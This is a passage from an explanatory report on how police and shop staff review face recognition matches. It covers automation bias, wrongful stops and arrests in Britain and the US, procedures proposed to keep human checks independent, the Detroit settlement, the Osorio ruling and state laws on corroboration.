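| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

The officers rejected more than a third of the software's alerts, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped had been misidentified. If all 16 rejected alerts were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known false matches, or 53 percent. The true figure may be lower, because nobody checked the identities of the people they let go.

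The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment caught about 80 percent of the hardest false matches, without knowing that software had produced them. The officers had less time and worse pictures, and they may have thought that a brief mistaken stop was better than letting a wanted person go. Automation bias may also have contributed to the gap between the two groups, since Fussey and Murray observed a presumption that officers should act on an alert.

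Operational records can seldom establish whether a face recognition alert influenced an officer's decision, because they start with the alert. They show what the officer decided after seeing it, but not what the same officer would have decided about the same two faces without it. Laboratory studies use a control group to make that comparison. A police force could approximate a control group by having other officers judge the stored image pairs later, mixed with pairs that the software had not matched, without telling them which were which.

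The software is far more accurate now. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces and receiving 2,077 alerts, ten of which the force counted as false. Officers made 962 arrests. There were fewer arrests than correct alerts partly because some people are on watchlists for other reasons, such as court-imposed conditions that officers want to check. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is worrying, though ten alerts is a small sample for estimating a rate.

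About 99.5 percent of alerts are correct, so an officer who agreed with every one would almost always be right. The force's success is therefore weak evidence that its officers can spot an error. They also get almost no practice at it, because the ten false alerts a year are spread over many officers.

In February 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, near London Bridge station after a false face recognition alert. He told the BBC that they held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a photo of his passport. The officers had a closer and better-lit view of him than any camera, but they still needed a document to conclude that the alert was wrong.

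But a document did settle it the same day. A live alert normally leads to a conversation in which the person can prove who they are, whereas Lipps had no chance to explain herself before marshals arrived with a warrant.

### Rite Aid

Shop staff usually have less training than the police and no power to look up someone's identity. The most detailed account of how they respond to alerts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. In December 2023 it filed a complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020.

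According to the FTC, Rite Aid built a gallery of tens of thousands of people whom it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, often using low-quality security footage or phone pictures. When the software matched a customer, employees got an alert on their phones. Depending on the alert, the company told them to follow the customer, ask the customer to leave or call the police. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on these matches followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of friends and family. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

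The agency also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy and had failed to train employees properly or warn them that matches could be wrong. A cashier without that training or warning had little reason to doubt an alert and might have got into trouble for ignoring one. Automation bias may not explain every case in which employees acted on an alert, since some may have doubted the match and followed their instructions anyway.

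Some errors were almost impossible for store employees to notice. The FTC described one gallery image that generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles, within five days. Nobody could have visited that many stores in that time. But an employee who got one of the alerts saw only one customer and one picture, so only someone checking the records of all the stores could have found the problem.

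Rite Aid settled the case, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations at trial. The order banned the company from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid said that it disagreed with the allegations, that they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of stores, and that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

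### Customers challenged in British shops

Many British retailers subscribe to Facewatch, a company that keeps a shared watchlist of people whom shops have reported for theft or abuse. When someone on the list enters a subscribing shop, staff receive an alert. Since 2024, British news media have reported that staff wrongly challenged several customers. The software did not cause all of these mistakes.

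In May 2024 the BBC reported the case of a woman it called Sara, which seems to have begun with a false match. An employee of Home Bargains, a discount chain, approached her in a shop, called her a thief and asked her to leave. Staff searched her bag, and she learned that she was banned from every shop that used the system. Facewatch later acknowledged the error. The employee could compare a picture with a customer a few feet away but still repeated the software's mistake.

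Staff made Danielle Horan leave two Home Bargains shops in Manchester in 2025. She eventually found out that a shop had reported her for stealing toilet rolls worth about £10, which she had paid for. The software had recognised her correctly, so a careful employee who compared her face with the picture would have agreed with it. The mistake was putting her on the watchlist, and only the shop's own sales records could reveal it.

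In early 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told Warren Rajah to leave. Facewatch said he was not on its watchlist, and Sainsbury's said its employees had approached the wrong person after a correct alert about somebody else. If so, the staff made the mistake, not the software. They knew from the alert that an offender was in the shop, and apparently picked out Rajah without comparing his face closely enough with the image in the alert.

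The employees knew that somebody in the shop had triggered an alert, so they may have looked for the customer who fitted best, as a witness does when she assumes that the culprit must be in the photo array. But they could also have misread a description or approached the man standing next to the right person. A public apology rarely includes enough detail to tell these explanations apart.

Facewatch has claimed an accuracy of 99.98 percent. Even if that is right, accurate software could not have prevented the errors in Horan's and Rajah's cases, because Horan's happened before the software compared any faces and Rajah's happened afterward. A retailer that counts only false matches will leave both cases out of its error rate.

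Better records exist for a trial in 25 New Zealand supermarkets, which the country's Privacy Commissioner reviewed in 2025. Two trained employees had to confirm each alert before anyone approached the customer. The system produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 and rejected the rest, about three in ten. Shop employees can evidently reject the software's matches when their employer asks them to check and gives them a colleague to check with. As in London, the totals do not show how many of the rejected alerts were correct, or how many the staff would have rejected if they had seen the faces without an alert.

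Rajah had to send Facewatch a photo of himself and a copy of his passport to find out that he was not on its list.

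## Procedures proposed to keep human checks independent

Psychologists and forensic scientists have proposed many ways to keep a human check independent of the software. Most control what the reviewer or witness knows, which helps against automation bias, but few address the risk that the software has matched an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Most come from fingerprint work or research on police lineups, and hardly any have been tested as complete procedures in face recognition.

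### Studying the probe image first

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) contains the most detailed proposal for reviewers. The order in which people receive the same information can change their decisions, so under LSU-E a reviewer examines the evidence from the crime before seeing anything about a suspect. The reviewer is never shown information that is irrelevant to the comparison. Relevant information that could bias the reviewer comes as late as possible, and the reviewer records any effect it has.

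*Operation makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2022) applies three criteria for ordering information to the identification of the dead after a plane crash. It recommends starting with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most essential to the decision. A leading question to the family, such as whether the deceased had a particular tooth removed, is strongly biasing.

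CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet in which the user lists each piece of information and its source, rates how biasing, objective and relevant it is from 1 (least) to 5 (most), and writes down how to limit any harm it might do. The table uses invented ratings to show how a police force might fill in the worksheet for a search that returned 20 candidates in a shop theft case.

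| Information | Biasing power | Objectivity | Relevance | When the analyst sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still of the thief | 1 | 4 | 5 | First, on its own |
| Candidates' photos and the dates they were taken | 3 | 4 | 5 | After making notes on the still |
| Similarity scores and ranking | 5 | 3 | 3 | After recording an answer for every candidate |
| Candidates' criminal records | 5 | 4 | 1 | Never |
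| A witness's pick | 5 | 2 | 1 | Never |

A colleague who takes no part in the comparison controls the information, and the review goes as follows:

1. The analyst studies the still. She notes that the man's left earlobe is attached and that a dark mark on his cheek could be a mole or a shadow, and writes down how sure she is of each. If the still shows too little, she stops here.
2. She sees the 20 photos in random order and compares each one with the still and her notes. For every candidate, she records an answer and her confidence in it.
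3. The colleague shows her the scores. She may change an answer, but the original stays on file together with her reason for changing it.
4. The detective receives both sets of answers and only then combines them with the rest of the case.

Making notes on the still before seeing a candidate's photo matters most when the still is poor. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, explain that fingerprint examiners tend to work backwards from the clearer print and may then see features in the blurred one that are not there. The police fingerprint unit they describe therefore lets examiners see the stored print only after they have analysed the mark from the crime scene. An analyst comparing faces could make a similar error by seeing a mole in a candidate's licence photo and then mistaking a shadow in the still for the same mole.

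The original version of the method also limits how much examiners may change their analysis after seeing the suspect's material, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. Under such a limit, an analyst who had been sure an earlobe was attached could not later decide it was not.

No experiment described here has tested the full procedure on a face search. In the closest one, by Hua and colleagues, volunteers judged each pair of faces before seeing the software's result. They still changed many correct answers when the software was wrong, so recording an answer first does not stop people from following the software. But those volunteers made no notes and did not have to justify a change. The procedure also preserves the first answer, which the detective can treat as the analyst's own judgement even if the analyst later changed it.

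There is also evidence that controlling the order of information is not enough on its own to prevent bias. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, discuss their experiment in which 308 laypeople assessed how likely an offender was to reoffend. Irrelevant facts about the case biased the assessments just as strongly when participants read them after using a standard risk assessment tool as when they read them before.

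Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who helped develop LSU-E and its worksheet, objected that the method would have excluded the irrelevant facts. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists who assess offenders have few rules about which facts are relevant, so they cannot easily exclude any. Relevance is easier to judge in a face comparison, because a criminal record has no bearing on whether two pictures show the same man. The experiment is therefore a good reason to hide records completely and to expect little from only delaying the scores.

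LSU-E takes time and usually needs a second person. Even a detective who works alone can write notes on the still image before opening the search results, and CSAFE considers the method useful at any stage of the work. But changing the order of information cannot hide from an analyst that the software proposed the faces on a candidate list.

### Hiding scores and records and shuffling the list

Asking reviewers to disregard a score is the easiest option, but it does not work well. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) describes the belief that willpower can remove a bias as an illusion and warns that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Wrong labels still affected students whom Fysh and Bindemann had told to ignore them, and a similar instruction did not clearly help in the Italian experiment with candidate lists.

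Stewart and Kukucka say the most cautious design would hide all scores and personal details and show the candidates in random order. The case for hiding criminal records is strongest, because an invented record changed whom participants in their study picked. Dror reports that experts in another forensic field, fingerprint analysis, learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40 percent of the time.

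Some personal details can properly rule out a candidate, such as having been in prison at the time of the crime. A colleague could check for these details and remove the candidates they rule out before the analyst sees the list.

The evidence for shuffling comes from fingerprint examiners, who favoured the top of the list. Gibb and Riemen report that the fingerprint unit was considering whether to shuffle its lists and remove the scores, but they say this needs more research. The main drawback of shuffling is the extra time it takes. If an analyst spends two minutes on each of 50 candidates and stops at the first convincing match, they will find a culprit whom the software ranked first in two minutes, but will need 51 minutes on average if the list is shuffled. However, an analyst who stops early can also accept a lookalike at the top without looking at the others.

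Stewart and Kukucka also suggest reminding reviewers that the culprit may not be on the list, and showing the candidates one at a time so that reviewers do not simply choose the best likeness. Both ideas come from lineup research. The Italian experiment gives some support to showing one face at a time, but only when similarity percentages are not shown.

None of these measures makes a lookalike easier to reject. White and colleagues showed passport staff eight faces in random order, without scores or personal details, and about half of the staff's decisions were wrong.

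### Adding faces of people known to be innocent

A candidate list has no fillers, meaning similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, so a mistaken reviewer always picks somebody the police can investigate. Stewart and Kukucka quote a comparison of such lists to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They propose adding fillers, such as people who died before the crime.

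The added faces would expose some mistakes whether the reviewer had trusted the software or been fooled by a resemblance. They would also let a police force estimate its error rate, which it cannot work out from records of searches and arrests. Suppose each list has 50 real candidates and 10 added faces that look just as much like the culprit. If reviewers pick an added face in 2 percent of searches, they probably pick an innocent candidate in about 10 percent, because each list has five times as many candidates as added faces. Reviewers could also learn of their mistakes, which they rarely do now.

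The added faces must resemble the culprit as closely as the candidates do, which is difficult. A police force might draw the added faces from a million photographs of dead people, while the candidates come from 49 million photographs of living people. In the bell curve model from the section on probability, the best match would then be 4.9 standard deviations above average among the dead and 5.6 among the living. Because the added faces would look less like the culprit, reviewers would reject them more easily, and the estimated error rate would be too low.

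If a reviewer picks an added face, another reviewer must start the search again. Researchers have proposed the same method for other kinds of forensic comparison, but nobody seems to have tested it with face recognition.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Fitzgerald lists a second reviewer's check as the last step in producing a lead, and advises lawyers to ask whether that reviewer knew the first reviewer's answer. People in the Maryland experiment followed a human's answers about as much as a computer's, so a second reviewer who knows a colleague found a match may repeat the colleague's mistake.

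If the first reviewer forwards only the matches she accepts, the second reviewer can infer her answer from the request, even if a name is left off the form. The second reviewer should therefore also receive pairs that the first reviewer rejected, mixed in with the others. This adds work, and a small police department may not have two people who can do it.

In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, a single reviewer accepted 67 percent of true matches and 21 percent of the hardest false ones, so a "yes" raises a candidate's chance of being the right person from 20 to 44 percent. If two reviewers made independent errors, both would accept 45 percent of true matches and 4.4 percent of these false ones, and two "yes" answers would raise the chance from 20 to 72 percent.

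Some lookalikes fool far more people than others, so two reviewers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose half of the false matches fool 5 percent of reviewers and the other half fool 37 percent. The average is still 21 percent, but both reviewers would accept 7 percent of the false matches, and their agreement would raise the chance that a match is correct to only about 62 percent. Requiring two "yes" answers would also lose more than half of the true matches. A police force could limit this loss by looking for other evidence when reviewers disagree, instead of dropping the candidate.

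Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up to let an error through. Dror argues that they line up more often in criminal cases because police, experts and witnesses influence one another, so one person's mistake can spread to the others. Using a second reviewer who does not know the first reviewer's answer removes one such influence, but the same blurred image can still mislead both.

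### Deciding whether to ask a witness

Requiring independent corroboration before any photo array helps against both routes to error because it makes an innocent candidate less likely to reach a witness. It does not make the witness better at rejecting a lookalike. It also stops some true matches from going further when the search is the only evidence. Where other evidence exists, such as phone records or fingerprints, the main drawback is the time needed to obtain it. The same reasoning applies to a suspect found through a composite sketch, which Fitzgerald groups with face searches.

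Fitzgerald also describes draft guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which was open for public comment until May 2026. The draft would require every lead to carry a disclaimer that the result is not a positive identification. Such a disclaimer is easy to add, but it does not specify what other evidence an officer should obtain. The report that named Robert Williams already carried such a warning, and the detective still requested a warrant without independent corroboration.

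Somebody who has only watched the video should not view a photo array as a witness. If that person does not know the suspect, they are only comparing faces, which a tested reviewer could probably do better. This rule may leave no usable witness when a shop's staff refuse to take part, as in the Williams case.

People who know the suspect well are an exception. Dror recommends showing them the video and asking whether they recognise anyone, rather than whether it shows a particular person. The police in the Alonzo Sawyer case could have asked his former parole officer this way. An open question prevents a suggested name from shaping the answer, but the viewer may still think of an innocent man who looks like the culprit.

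### Showing the photo array

The table lists the procedures proposed for the array itself. The evidence for all of them comes mainly from lineup research, most of which did not involve a suspect found by face recognition.

| Procedure | Does it reduce the influence of the match? | Does it protect an innocent lookalike? | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not mention the search | Yes | No | Experiments on other suggestive remarks | Almost none before the array |
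| Use an administrator who does not know the suspect | Yes, it prevents hints | No, he still looks most like the culprit | Many lineup experiments | Another officer, or a computer |
| Warn that the culprit may be absent | Partly | Partly, because fewer witnesses pick anybody | Many lineup experiments | Possibly some missed culprits |
| Choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the candidate does | No | Yes | Indirect | Suitable fillers are scarce and witnesses may miss more culprits |
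| Record confidence at once | No | No | Lineup research and wrongful convictions | About a minute |

Keeping the search from the witness does not justify leaving it out of the warrant application. It is harder to keep the search from employees when their shop ran it, because they may have heard about the match from colleagues before the police arrive. After the photo array, the police can ask the witness what she had heard about the suspect and record her answer.

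Only the choice of fillers reduces the candidate's advantage. A force could choose fillers who resemble the probe image about as closely as the candidate does. This would depart from the National Academies guide, which recommends fillers who match the witness's description, because the description reflects what the witness remembers. Fillers who resemble the probe image could come from the same pool of known innocent people that a force would add to its candidate lists.

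In Argueta and colleagues' experiment, 20.2 percent of students picked the lookalike from the largest gallery. Using fillers that were equally good likenesses could have reduced that share to 10.4 percent.

Better fillers would probably also lower the share of students who picked the culprit when he was there, which was 54.9 percent with the original fillers. But a pick would still be stronger evidence than before as long as that share stayed above about 28 percent.

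The Bristol experiment makes it uncertain whether software can find fillers who work this well, so people should also judge the likeness before the police use a photo.

Recording the witness's confidence immediately preserves the most useful statement of how sure the witness was, though it does not prevent a mistake. In Uriah Courtney's case, the victim had doubts early on but was certain at the trial. Early confidence can also be misplaced, as when the manager who picked Robert Dillon immediately wrote that she was 100 percent sure.

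### Choosing and training reviewers

Testing people before they become reviewers addresses the lookalike problem more directly than hiding information does, because some people are much better at telling similar faces apart. Job titles and years of service are poor substitutes for a test. Fitzgerald cites the 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, in which 150 novices had an error rate of 19 percent. The 99 professional facial reviewers had error rates of 24 percent if they did 1 to 10 reviews a day, 18 percent if they did 11 to 50, and 10 percent if they did more.

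People with the heaviest workload may be better at comparing faces because they practise more, or because their employers give the most work to those who are good at it. Either way, a detective who compares faces only occasionally may do no better than a novice.

A single test may not be enough to select reviewers. Curley and colleagues recommend adding other tests to the usual face memory test, such as a five-part test from Berlin that includes comparing photographs and searching for a face in a crowd. A force should also test candidates on the kind of images it searches. However, few staff may pass, and those who do would have to review matches for everybody else.

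The evidence for training is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent. Edakoth and colleagues are more positive, citing research in which inexperienced people matched faces more accurately after being told to compare particular features. These views are compatible because "training" can mean either a one-hour course or a long apprenticeship.

Practice without feedback is unlikely to help much, because people cannot learn from mistakes they never discover. This may explain why the Australian passport staff, despite years of work, did no better than students. Training with known answers could provide that feedback, as could adding faces of people known to be innocent to real candidate lists.

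Training to compare faces does not necessarily protect against bias. Stewart and Kukucka found only one study that directly compared how susceptible forensic experts and novices were to bias, and in it misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. However, professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which gives an innocent candidate some protection regardless of what the examiners have been told.

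SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, says that only trained personnel should review search results. But police forces still lack an agreed measure of competence. According to NIST, separate standards for training facial reviewers and facial examiners to competency are under development.

### Choosing software whose errors people can catch

Edakoth and colleagues advise buyers to consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors. This targets the lookalike problem because it favours software whose closest matches look different to a person.

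Researchers tested the idea with face recognition, but a buyer would need many more face pairs than they used, preferably of the same quality as the images police search. The international testing standards they discuss measure the algorithm's accuracy, not the combined accuracy of the algorithm and its reviewer.

A buyer should also count how many errors the software makes before human review. If it makes fewer, fewer may get through overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them, as with stricter thresholds.

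### Combining separate judgements

A police force could obtain separate judgements from a person and the software and combine them with a formula, instead of asking the person to approve the software's answer. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) tested this on existing data from two face matching tests.

In the main test, 73 people judged 84 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. They were 27 forensic face examiners, 32 students, and 14 people without face identification training who were attending a professional meeting on the subject. Participants had 30 seconds for each pair and rated it from 1 (sure it showed the same person) to 5 (sure it showed different people). None saw the software's answer.

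The researchers converted the software's similarity measure to the same scale and averaged it with each person's rating. If the software gave a pair 1.2 and a reviewer gave it 4, the combined rating would be 2.6. Higher ratings still meant the faces were more likely to belong to different people.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen different-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen same-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

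Combining a person's judgment with the software's helped most when the two were about equally accurate, a pattern the researchers call the proximal accuracy rule. In the main test, the gap in accuracy and the benefit had a correlation of −0.90. The software's AUC was 0.947, and a person could score up to about 0.092 lower and still improve the result. People who scored well below that threshold usually made the result less accurate than the software alone.

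The researchers repeated the analysis with different software on a test in which 184 people had judged 20 difficult pairs. The table shows the average AUC for both tests. For the last row, they combined ratings only for people whose accuracy was close enough to the software's, and otherwise used the software's answer alone.

| | Main test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
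| Software combined with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Software combined only with suitable people | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Including everybody raised the average in the main test, but about a quarter of the combinations were worse than the software alone. In the second test, the weakest people lowered the average to below the software's. Choosing suitable people solved this in both tests, although the acceptable gap was much larger in the second, at 0.188.

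The same rule applied when the researchers combined two people's ratings. Pairs chosen to give the best overall results did about as well as the selective combination with software in the main test, but worse in the second. A police force that uses two reviewers should therefore pair people of similar tested ability, since a weak reviewer can worsen a strong one's results.

The results support keeping a person involved even when the software is more accurate, but they may overstate the gain. Phillips and colleagues used the same data to set the acceptable gap and to measure the benefit. The two programs were also several years old, and fewer people would come close to the accuracy of a current one. The tests used pairs of photographs, so they do not show what would happen with the closest lookalikes from a gallery of millions.

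An average can also hide decisive evidence. If a reviewer sees a scar on the candidate that the thief clearly did not have, the software's high score should not outweigh it. Police would need a rule that lets a clear, documented difference exclude a candidate. The selective method also replaces the weaker reviewers' judgement with the software's, which is a drawback for a government that promises human review.

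### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

The main objection to hiding the software's verdict is that doing so may lower accuracy, since volunteers in the experiments usually judged pairs of faces more accurately when they could see the verdict of good software.

But those volunteers were still less accurate than the software alone. If accuracy were the only aim, the police could remove the reviewer and save time. A human check is useful only if it adds information that the software did not provide.

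Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches, of which 950 are correct. A reviewer who copies every verdict is right 95 percent of the time, but the detective learns nothing from her agreement. Another reviewer does not know the verdicts and accepts 67 percent of the true matches and 21 percent of the false ones, as in the hardest band of Edakoth and colleagues' experiment. She is right only about 68 percent of the time, but the detective does learn something from her answers, because a match has a 98 percent chance of being correct if she accepts it and an 89 percent chance if she rejects it.

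Her rejection is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, but usually not to drop the candidate. The detective loses nothing by hiding the verdict from her, because he can still combine it with her answer afterwards.

Some forensic examiners argue that background information can help them reach the right conclusion. Stewart and Kukucka reply that an examiner may then be right for the wrong reasons, and that a court may count the same information twice.

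Independent checks are harder with live alerts, because an officer who receives one already knows the software found a match. A force could occasionally send officers test alerts that pair images of two different people, and have a supervisor reveal the test before anyone is stopped. This would measure how often officers catch errors and give them some practice, but each test would distract them for a few seconds, during which they might miss a real suspect.

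## Laws, settlements and court rulings on confirming a match

American police departments usually tell officers to treat a face recognition match only as an investigative lead. In the version of this rule that Wessler quotes, the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more" and tells officers to corroborate it with other facts. The rule forbids an arrest based on the match alone, but it does not define corroboration. As Robert Dillon's lawyers argue, an officer can reasonably think he has complied once a witness picks the suspect from a photo array.

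The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office seems to have reasoned this way about Jalil Richardson, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Investigators were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car in a grocery store car park, and the software returned Richardson as an 85 percent match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Reason found only one other investigative step, a photo lineup shown to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in jail. The sheriff's office said it was incorrect to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor, which is formally true if a lineup counts as separate evidence.

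### The Detroit settlement

In 2023, after the public learned of his department's third wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a face recognition search to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect", according to Wessler.

In June 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit without admitting liability. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay him $300,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes the agreement and two revised police directives, one on face recognition and one on lineups. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the city may not weaken the new protections.

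The most important clause stops detectives from going straight from a face recognition search to a photo array. A supervisor must first make sure that reliable, independent evidence points to the suspect, and the face recognition lead does not count. Officers also may not arrest anyone or ask for a warrant based only on a lead and a lineup identification; they need "additional independent reliable evidence". The department's 2019 policy required only "further investigation", while the new one requires "further independent investigation".

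The directive lists eyewitness testimony among the ways to establish probable cause, and the form detectives fill in has a box for "witness statements". A detective could tick that box when a witness has given independent evidence, such as the thief's number plate, but also when a witness has only said that the candidate's photo looks like the thief. The two senior officers who must approve the request would have to notice the difference.

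Several rules for the array itself address the influence of the match:

- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view an array, which would have excluded the contractor who picked Williams.
- Investigators may not tell the witness that they used face recognition.
- The officer who shows the photos must not know which one is the suspect's, and must show them one at a time.
- The witness must record how confident they are at the time of the lineup.

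Another rule forbids the police to include the photo that the software returned in the array, but they may still use a different photo of the same person. The detective in the Williams case had already done so, and the contractor picked Williams anyway. The directive also tells officers to avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, such as faces found by face recognition, although these fillers would make an innocent lookalike stand out less. A lookalike's protection therefore depends mainly on the evidence that the police must find before the array.

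The directive also restricts face recognition searches by Detroit police to suspects in first-degree home invasions and violent crimes such as robbery or homicide, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify. A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, but the directive does not require hiding the first examiner's choice from the second.

When detectives request a warrant for someone found through a face recognition search, they must attach a report on the search. The report must include the original probe image and any edited version, and describe anything in the image that could make the result less reliable. It must also state how many other photos of the candidate were in the database. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), this shows how many photos of the same person the search failed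 to return as a lead. In the Williams case, it would have shown that the software matched his expired licence photo but not his newer one. But the form has no space for the candidate's rank or similarity score, so a judge would not have learned that an examiner chose Williams over eight higher-ranked candidates.

If prosecutors charge anyone in a case where the police used face recognition, the investigator must give the prosecutors the search reports. The ACLU notes that defence lawyers may then be able to obtain the reports from the prosecutors. The reports could also help a defendant whom the software did not name, because they might show that the police first suspected someone else.

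All officers must receive annual training on both directives. Detectives in units that use face recognition also learn how a search works, why poor images cause errors, and that the software is less accurate for people with darker skin. The required topics do not include automation bias. Under the directive, any violation of the face recognition policy is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

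The agreement also gave the department 180 days to audit its past cases. Auditors had to use a log of search requests, begun in February 2017, to find every arrest or warrant up to August 2023 that followed a face recognition lead. For each one, they had to record whether the police had held a lineup and what independent evidence the police had. If an arrest or warrant rested only on a lead, or only on a lead and a lineup, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

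Such an audit can show how often Detroit police relied on a face recognition match and a witness's lineup pick, but not how often witnesses rejected the software's candidate, because it covers only cases that led to an arrest or warrant. The agreement does not require the department to publish the results or contact the people it arrested. That matters most for anyone who pleaded guilty. An ACLU lawyer quoted by White says that people charged on the basis of a scan and a lineup often face strong pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record.

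### The Osorio ruling

The Detroit agreement binds only one police department. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether the US Constitution allows an arrest based on an unchecked match.

Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the most detailed account of the ruling. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and the bank's cameras recorded the man's face clearly. Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, ran a still through face recognition software, which returned a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile also belonged to Osorio, but his reasons are not on record.

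In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools", compared it with the video, and seen that the men matched. He did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he was in custody until he got bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after Osorio showed that he had been working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

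Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to dismiss the suit before either side had gathered evidence. Meredith, who had to assume at that stage that Osorio's allegations were true, refused to dismiss it. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody committed a crime.

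A valid warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest. The officer loses that protection if he made misleading statements to get the warrant, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of his account would not have justified an arrest. Meredith found that only the "investigative tools" and the matching photos connected Osorio with the bank. The rest of the complaint described the crime. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio.

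Kilmer cited an earlier case in which a court held that merely failing to verify information does not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith replied that the officer in that case had relied on an FBI file and that nobody had accused him of misleading a judge. In Meredith's view, failing to check the FBI's work was very different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that Osorio had cited no case against relying solely on face recognition. Meredith answered that earlier rulings barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence or using recklessly false statements to obtain an arrest. He added that some conduct is so obviously unlawful that no similar case is needed. He gave the example of a detective who asks a Magic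 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person in the street and then requests a warrant for the first one who gets a yes.

Meredith conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. But Kilmer could not have known from the match alone whether the culprit was in the gallery, and according to the lawsuit he did nothing to find out. His department's policy also required further investigation.

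The decision came at an early stage, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He could still receive immunity if later evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it came from a single trial judge.

The ruling leaves open the harder question of whether a match that a person has confirmed can justify an arrest. Kilmer said he compared the photos himself, but the pictures in the lawsuit show two men with different head shapes, features and skin tones. Meredith could therefore treat his comparison as no independent judgement. A judge might decide differently if the candidate closely resembled the culprit and the officer had made careful notes. No witness picked Osorio, so the ruling also does not settle whether a match and a pick from a photo array together justify an arrest.

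### What state laws count as corroboration

Several states have turned the "lead only" rule into law. The table compares the wording of four of these laws with the Detroit agreement.

| Law or agreement | Wording | Could a pick from a photo array satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2020 | Police may combine a match with "other information and evidence lawfully obtained" | Yes |
| Maine, 2021 | A match does not establish probable cause "without other evidence" | Yes |
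| Virginia, 2022 | A match "shall not be included in an affidavit to establish probable cause" | Yes, because the pick can stand alone |
| Maryland, 2024 | Police need "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification" | Disputed |
| Detroit settlement, 2024 | Police need "additional independent reliable evidence" besides the lead and the lineup | No |

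Washington and Maine require evidence other than a face recognition match. A witness's identification of the suspect is other evidence in the ordinary sense of the words, and neither law requires it to be independent of the suspect's resemblance to the culprit.

Maryland's wording is stricter but still unclear. "Independently obtained" could mean that the police obtained the evidence in a separate step, such as a lineup, or that the evidence does not depend on the search at all. In a letter about the state's model policy, the ACLU of Maryland asked for an explicit statement that a photo lineup is not sufficient, since false matches often closely resemble the real culprit. Without such a statement, an officer might think the law encourages lineups, because "positive identification" is a common term for a witness's pick.

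ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. Other places have banned police use of face recognition altogether, which avoids the problem of defining corroboration. Wessler counted more than 20 such jurisdictions in 2024, including Boston and San Francisco.

### What judges and defendants learn about the search

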